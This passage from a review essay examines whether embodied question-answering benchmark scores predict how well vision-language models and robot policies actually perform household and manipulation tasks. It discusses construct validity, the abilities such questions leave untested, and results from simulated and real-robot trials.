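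Nine models are also too few to rule out a useful relation between question-answering scores and success at acting. The correlation of −0.194 on Libero-Long has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.76 to 0.54. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

### Policies that act but cannot answer

Evidence from one robot policy suggests that a policy can be good at control without being able to answer questions. Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested π0, a policy built on PaliGemma and trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Its exact-match scores were near zero on all five language tasks, including SQA3D, which has questions about a room from a described position, and RoboVQA, which has questions about robot tasks. More than 90% of its answers were invalid,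 and many were the fragment "increa" repeated.

π0 isn't designed to produce text. Its developers had disconnected the part of PaliGemma that generates words and added one that generates movements. To get any answers, Guruprasad and colleagues put π0's trained weights into a complete copy of PaliGemma with its original word-generating part. But robot training had changed the weights without keeping them compatible with that part.

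PIQA, one of the five tasks, shows that the scores can't measure only lost knowledge. Each question offers two solutions to an everyday physical problem, and the model has to pick the one that works. A model that knew nothing but always picked one of the two would get about half right, so a score near zero means that the model didn't produce usable answers. Guruprasad and colleagues also report no run with unmodified PaliGemma, which would have shown how much the robot training lowered the scores.

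The same pattern appears in other tests. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot training cut Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. *TwinBrainVLA* attributes the drop to overwritten visual knowledge, but random answers would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model's output was also broken.

Some knowledge does seem to disappear. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) avoids the output problem by having a policy show its answer through its movements. OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, did much worse than the VLM it came from in nearly every category, including traffic signs and weather symbols. Colour was the exception, perhaps because the tasks in robot recordings often require telling objects apart by colour. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) instead trains simple classifiers on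 the models' internal layers to test whether they still contain information about counts, attributes and states.

The loss isn't inevitable either. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes VLM2VLA, a policy that kept nearly all of its question-answering ability through lighter training that left most of the original weights unchanged. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore abilities lost in robot training by merging the policy's parameters with another model's. Merging can make a policy useful for conversation again, but it wouldn't show that the policy had kept its knowledge, since that knowledge could have come from the other model.

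A very low question-answering score is poor evidence that a policy can't act. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own version of π0, it completed 3.5 Calvin tasks per chain and matched the best SimplerEnv score in their table. They didn't test it on question answering, but the model is not designed to produce answers.

### Control without retraining the model

Retraining complicates all of these comparisons because the model that answers the questions is no longer the model that controls the robot. Studies that leave the VLM unchanged avoid this problem.

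*Embodied Arena* (2025), a platform that compares more than 30 models on 22 benchmarks, has separate leaderboards for question answering, navigation and task planning. Comparing the models' ranks on the three would be a simple test of whether question-answering scores predict success at acting, but agreement between them would be hard to interpret. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so the ranks may agree even if the questions don't test anything specific to acting. Task planning also means breaking an instruction into steps, which is much closer to answering a question than moving an arm is. *Embodied Arena* even classifies parts of VSI-Bench and RoboVQA, both question-answering benchmarks, as task planning. If those items count towards the planning scores, the test would partly compare question-answering scores with each other.

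Two agents can answer questions about equally well but navigate very differently. On EXPRESS-Bench, *EmbodiedBrain* beat QwenNav-8B by 1.15 points on answer quality but by 8.54 on path efficiency. In Garg and colleagues' ProcTHOR runs, an agent that never reached a target still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly.

In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering and action in the same simulated homes. For most of their policies, they froze the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model (VLM), and trained only a separate part that produces movements. For each of 14 manipulation tasks, they compared the VLM's accuracy on questions about the task with the policy's success at it. The rank correlations for five versions of the policy ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, all above the 5% significance threshold of about 0.54 for 14 tasks.

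These correlations compare tasks, whereas *VLM4VLA* and *RoboBench* compare models. The correlations indicate that a policy tends to succeed at the tasks its VLM understands, which could help a designer predict where a robot will fail. But a task with large, well-separated objects may simply be easier both to answer questions about and to carry out. In ten navigation tasks, accuracy on direction questions had little correlation with success.

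Chen and colleagues also marked the correct target in the policy's camera image, in effect supplying the answer to the spatial question. Success in new arrangements rose from 41.6% to 60.3%. Some failures therefore came from misidentifying the target, but many remained even when it was marked.

### MotorMind's diagnostic questions

In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), an unchanged VLM controls the robot directly. The model proposes movements, such as going forward 12 millimetres, and a program carries them out. The model then gets new camera images and decides what to do next.

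Before building the system, Li and colleagues created 240 questions about the decisions such a robot has to make, using images from expert demonstrations in Libero. An AI coding agent with access to the simulator's data drafted the questions and answers, and a human expert corrected them. A third of the questions are about which movement to make next, a third about whether the last movement made progress, and a third about whether the current step is complete. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

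| Model | Next movement | Progress | Completion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 52.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 18.8 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 43.8 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 39.2 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 37.5 |

Next-movement questions are harder to guess than the other two types because they have 14 possible answers instead of two. On progress questions, every model except GPT-6 Astra scored within about one standard error of the 50% expected from guessing.

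Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 66.7% of the unperturbed tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a version of Libero with added variations, when it ran inside Li and colleagues' program. It did so despite getting none of the 19 questions about rotating the gripper right and barely being able to judge progress. After a wrong movement, the program gives the model a new image and another decision, so it can correct mistakes that would be final in a question-answering test. When Li and colleagues removed the ability to change the plan, success fell to 36.7%.

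The questions do identify real weaknesses. The model answered only 65% of the completion questions correctly, and declaring a step complete too early was a major cause of failure on the robot tasks. But the most common cause of failure was picking out the wrong object or place, which none of the three question types tests separately.

Success rose from 66.7% to 83.3% when OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol replaced Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Li and colleagues conclude that better general models may lead directly to better robot control. The comparison seems to use 30 episodes per model, because each result for a group of tasks is a multiple of 10%. If so, the gain is five episodes, or about 1.5 standard errors. GPT-6 Sol isn't among the six models that answered the diagnostic questions. Only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has both a question score and a control score, so the experiment can't show whether question scores predict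 success at control.

### What the evidence leaves open

The strongest VLMs are mostly missing from these comparisons because turning a model into a policy requires access to its weights. On single-view questions in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1%, while Qwen3.5-4B, the model used in the policies, scored 46.8%. A relation between question-answering scores and success at acting might be clear across that wider range of scores, even if it is hard to see among small models with similar scores.

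Nearly all the control tests also took place in simulation, and some of the benchmarks may reward imitation more than understanding. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) examines how much success on Libero a system could achieve just by retrieving stored demonstrations. In tests by Li and colleagues, the trained policy π0.5 completed 98.3% of the original tasks but only 23.3% when the task itself changed. A policy that repeats familiar movements hardly needs the abilities that spatial questions test, so a weak correlation on such a benchmark doesn't rule out a stronger one on less familiar tasks.

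There is hardly any evidence on whether scores on existence, counting or spatial questions alone predict success at acting. *VLM4VLA* averages a counting benchmark with 17 others, and *RoboBench* combines spatial relations with timing and causes. Neither gives a separate correlation for existence or counting. A high counting score on an EQA benchmark therefore has no demonstrated link to a robot's success at a task such as setting a table for four.

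A designer could test for such a link in a single model by asking the question an action depends on and then running the action. Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug 200 times, and before each attempt the designer asks its model which drawer the mug is in. If the robot succeeds in 72 of the 120 trials with a correct answer (60%) and in 24 of the 80 with a wrong one (30%), the difference is more than four standard errors. Some drawers may be harder both to see into and to open, which could explain the difference, so the designer should also give the model the correct answer in a random half of the trials and check whether the robot succeeds more often in those trials.

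## What the questions leave out of agent competence

Even if an EQA benchmark has balanced answers, no known shortcuts and a fair scoring rule, a high score on it may be weak evidence that an agent could work in a kitchen. The strength of that evidence depends on what the benchmark's designers claim to measure.

### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks and defines it as how well a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. A score that is good evidence for a narrow claim can therefore be poor evidence for a broader one.

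Content validity concerns whether the test items cover all the important aspects of the ability. A test of household competence with only counting questions lacks it, however good the questions are. Discriminant validity concerns what else could have produced the score, such as general knowledge or skill at multiple choice. The blind runs on EQA v1 showed this problem. Ecological and predictive validity concern whether results carry over to real settings and later performance. Researchers check this by comparing question-answering scores with robot control.

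Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The six conferences don't include the one where OpenEQA appeared, so these figures describe neighbouring fields. The figures also depend on expert judgement, and reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attempts to measure construct validity numerically.

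In a worked example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for that subject, but they want more clarity when people use it to measure logical reasoning. EQA has a similar gap between answering questions about a home and understanding the world.

### What the designers claim

Das and colleagues assign an ability to each question type. Existence questions test object detection, location questions test scene recognition, and preposition questions test spatial reasoning. They present the dataset as a curriculum that others can extend, so they don't claim it covers everything an agent needs. Their long-term goal is an agent that can perceive, communicate and act, but none of their nine question types requires the agent to change anything in the house.

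Majumdar and colleagues argue that EQA is both a useful application and a way to evaluate an agent's understanding of the world. The first claim needs little further argument, since answering questions is the actual task for smart glasses that are supposed to tell their owner where the office badge is. For the second, they argue in Meta's announcement that we can find out how well an embodied agent understands something by asking it questions, as we do with people.

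The best argument for these benchmarks is that they can isolate failures in abilities that most household tasks depend on, such as finding and counting objects. A robot that can't find the mug can't fetch it, and one that miscounts the guests will lay the wrong number of places. A failed robot trial often doesn't show which ability was missing. Asking questions also takes less time and money than running trials. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of an OpenAI model controlling robots, a single manipulation trial on a real humanoid took over an hour. Even in simulation, one episode of a nearly solved benchmark took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly a dollar.

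This is a good reason to take low scores seriously, except for policies such as π0 that can't produce usable answers. It is a much weaker reason to trust high scores. Suppose a robot finds the mug in 95% of kitchens and delivers it in 60% of those, so it succeeds 57% of the time. If it found every mug, its question score would be perfect, but it would still deliver only 60% of them.

The comparison with people also assumes what the test is supposed to establish. When someone describes a kitchen accurately, we expect them to be able to open the fridge, because nearly everyone who can do the first can do the second. We don't know whether that is true of a new model. Even for people, driving examiners require a road test as well as a theory test.

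### Abilities against question types

The table compares seven abilities that a household robot needs with the three question types of IQUAD V1.

| Ability | Existence | Counting | Spatial relation | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | finding the object | finding every object | locating the object | grip, force, and where the robot has to stand |
| Multi-step planning | where to search next | searching everywhere once | which place to open | the order of actions that change the scene |
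| Recovery from error | looking again | looking again | looking again | dealing with a spill or a dropped cup |
| Changing scenes | no | no | no | food that cooks, objects that people move |
| Knowing when to ask | no | no | no | noticing an unclear request and asking about it |
| Avoiding harm | a hazard, if the question names it | no | a hazard's position, if the question names it | noticing a hazard unprompted |
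| Working with people | no | no | no | dividing the work and keeping track of a partner |

IQUAD V1 comes closest to manipulation when the agent opens a fridge or a drawer. But the agent does this with one command and never has to grip a handle.

The abilities these questions don't test matter in practice. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the designers of PARTNR, a benchmark of collaborative household tasks, who found that models at the time coordinated poorly, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors. An agent with any of these weaknesses could still answer every question in IQUAD V1 correctly.

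The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of places. *BridgeEQA* (2025), a benchmark for bridge inspection, criticises earlier benchmarks for concentrating on homes with simple layouts and on simple questions about number and colour. A good score on those earlier benchmarks is little evidence that an agent can find cracks in a bridge.

### Making breakfast

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot in a simulated one-bedroom flat. The model received requests such as making breakfast before the resident leaves. It had the robot's cameras and joint readings but no demonstrations. The steps below are one way to carry out that request.

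| Step | Question that would check part of it | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to serve | none | what the resident wants, and how much time there is |
| Find the bacon | Is there bacon in the fridge? (existence, spatial) | pulling the door open |
| Check the supply of eggs | How many eggs are there? (counting) | nothing, if the eggs are in view |
| Take out the bacon | Is the bacon on the top shelf? (spatial) | keeping the door open while reaching in |
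| Close the fridge | none of the three types | remembering to do it |
| Fry the eggs | Is there a pan on the stove? (spatial) | working the controls and judging the heat |
| Turn off the burner | none of the three types | doing it in time |
| Serve the food | Is there a plate on the table? (existence, spatial) | carrying the food without spilling it |

The three question types fully check one of the eight steps and partly check four others.

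GPT-6 Astra had trouble with several skills that these questions don't test. It opened the fridge and held the door with one arm, but from where the robot stood, the door blocked the other arm from reaching the bacon. When the robot let go of the door to reach in, the door swung shut. Correctly answering a question about which shelf the bacon was on wouldn't have helped.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to put groceries away. It opened the fridge for the milk and left it open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It might well have answered correctly if asked whether the fridge was open, but the question would have directed its attention to the fridge. An agent doing a task has to think of the fridge without being prompted.

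In another run, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and the simulated stove stayed on in the meantime. The burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. An ordinary question-answering test would have given the decision full marks because it doesn't penalise slow answers. There were only a few runs, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

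The researchers also sketch a scoring rule that includes time. Toast alone scores 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1. The breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes, then loses value steadily, reaching zero at 30 minutes. If we multiply the two factors, egg and toast after 12 minutes score 0.8, while the full breakfast after 24 minutes scores 1 × (30 − 24) / 15 = 0.4. The numbers are illustrative, but a rule like this counts the agent's thinking time, which the step-based efficiency measures in EQA do not.

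### Question sets with wider coverage

Newer question sets cover more of the abilities in the table. ERQA-Plus, by Yang and Fernando, contains 1,766 questions about 711 images, mostly from a robot's cameras. Its 12 categories include the order of steps in a task, people's intentions, people's roles and path planning. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 83.4% overall and 60.0% on path planning.

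More than half of the questions are still about objects and spatial relations. All the published path-planning scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that this category has only 15 questions. The standard error of the 60.0% path-planning score would then be about 13 points. The scores for people's roles are also consistent with 15 questions. Yang and Fernando list inferring intentions as one of the models' persistent weaknesses, but the best model scored 92.1% on it, well above its own average.

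*ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers changing scenes and faulty requests. It sorts 4,324 questions about 386 videos under 30 abilities. Of these questions, 248 concern something that changes, such as what was playing on a screen before the robot turned to a whiteboard. Others contain an ambiguous, wrong or missing reference, which an agent has to notice before it can ask its owner what they meant. *NoisyEQA* (2024) also tests whether agents can detect and correct faulty questions.

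LongVA-7B, an open video model, scored 45.1% on ECBench's static scenes, 17.8% on changing scenes and 8.1% on questions that test whether a model trusts the user's wording too much. GPT-4o without images scored 28.3%, 8.6% and 1.8%, partly because Dang and colleagues revised questions that it kept answering correctly without the video. Stronger models have since appeared, so the low scores on changing scenes are better evidence of a gap in earlier tests than of what models can do now.

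Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) go furthest towards action in *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision*. Their dataset, EQA-Decision, has more than four million question-answer pairs, about a million of them "instant decision" questions about what to do next. To make these, they took recordings of people and robots at work and picked frames between two labelled actions no more than five seconds apart. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the labels on either side and a description of the task, and it summarised the situation for the question and answer.

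The stored answer thus depends on what the person or robot in the recording did. If a cook cracked the eggs before turning on the stove, a model that would turn on the stove first may be marked wrong, although both orders lead to fried eggs. EQA-Decision also has questions about how far a task has progressed, and Gong and colleagues calculate those answers from frame numbers. A robot that spends the first half of a recording fumbling for a cup could therefore count as half finished.

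The main limitation is that a model can choose the right action but be unable to carry it out, and better answers wouldn't change that. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra completed 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects but none of 11 trials of inserting a plug, even though "insert the plug" would have been a correct answer in all 11.

A question set also fixes the next image in advance, whereas a robot's last action affects the situation it faces next. In one simulated task, a cup tipped over early on. GPT-6 Astra set it upright and went on pouring, but it couldn't undo the spill, and the attempt failed.

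The model may also have to move a camera to get the view it needs. Using a one-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra failed to put a flower in a vase because the gripper camera couldn't show the vase's opening. With a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then succeeded. A question that included a picture of the opening would have skipped this step.

### Direct tests of acting

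In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practises a task in five scenes and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants.

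OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit, and on that measure the two scored 71.0 and 57.5 out of 100.

Success varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. The other 21 came from 60 episodes across the remaining six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher episodes across all models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The dish starts on the table, so asking a model where it is would hardly have predicted the dishwasher failures.

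A score for acting also depends on both the model and the control method. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. On RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7% of episodes when it set joint angles and in 15.6% when it set gripper positions. It reached 54.2% when it had demonstrations to study and reviewed movements proposed by a trained policy.

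Results on real robots are lower than the best simulated ones but rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by other models. Across the five benchmarks covered in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier.

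Tests that require an agent to act also have validity problems. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household activities, the bacon task counts as complete once the bacon has passed a certain temperature, even if it has burned and the stove is still on. Many simulators also pause while the model computes. The standard limits in RoboDojo allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

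Designers can also be wrong about which ability a task requires. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. But robots with only cameras learned to do both from demonstrations. Success at these tasks therefore shows directly that a robot can do them, but is poor evidence that it has a sense of touch.
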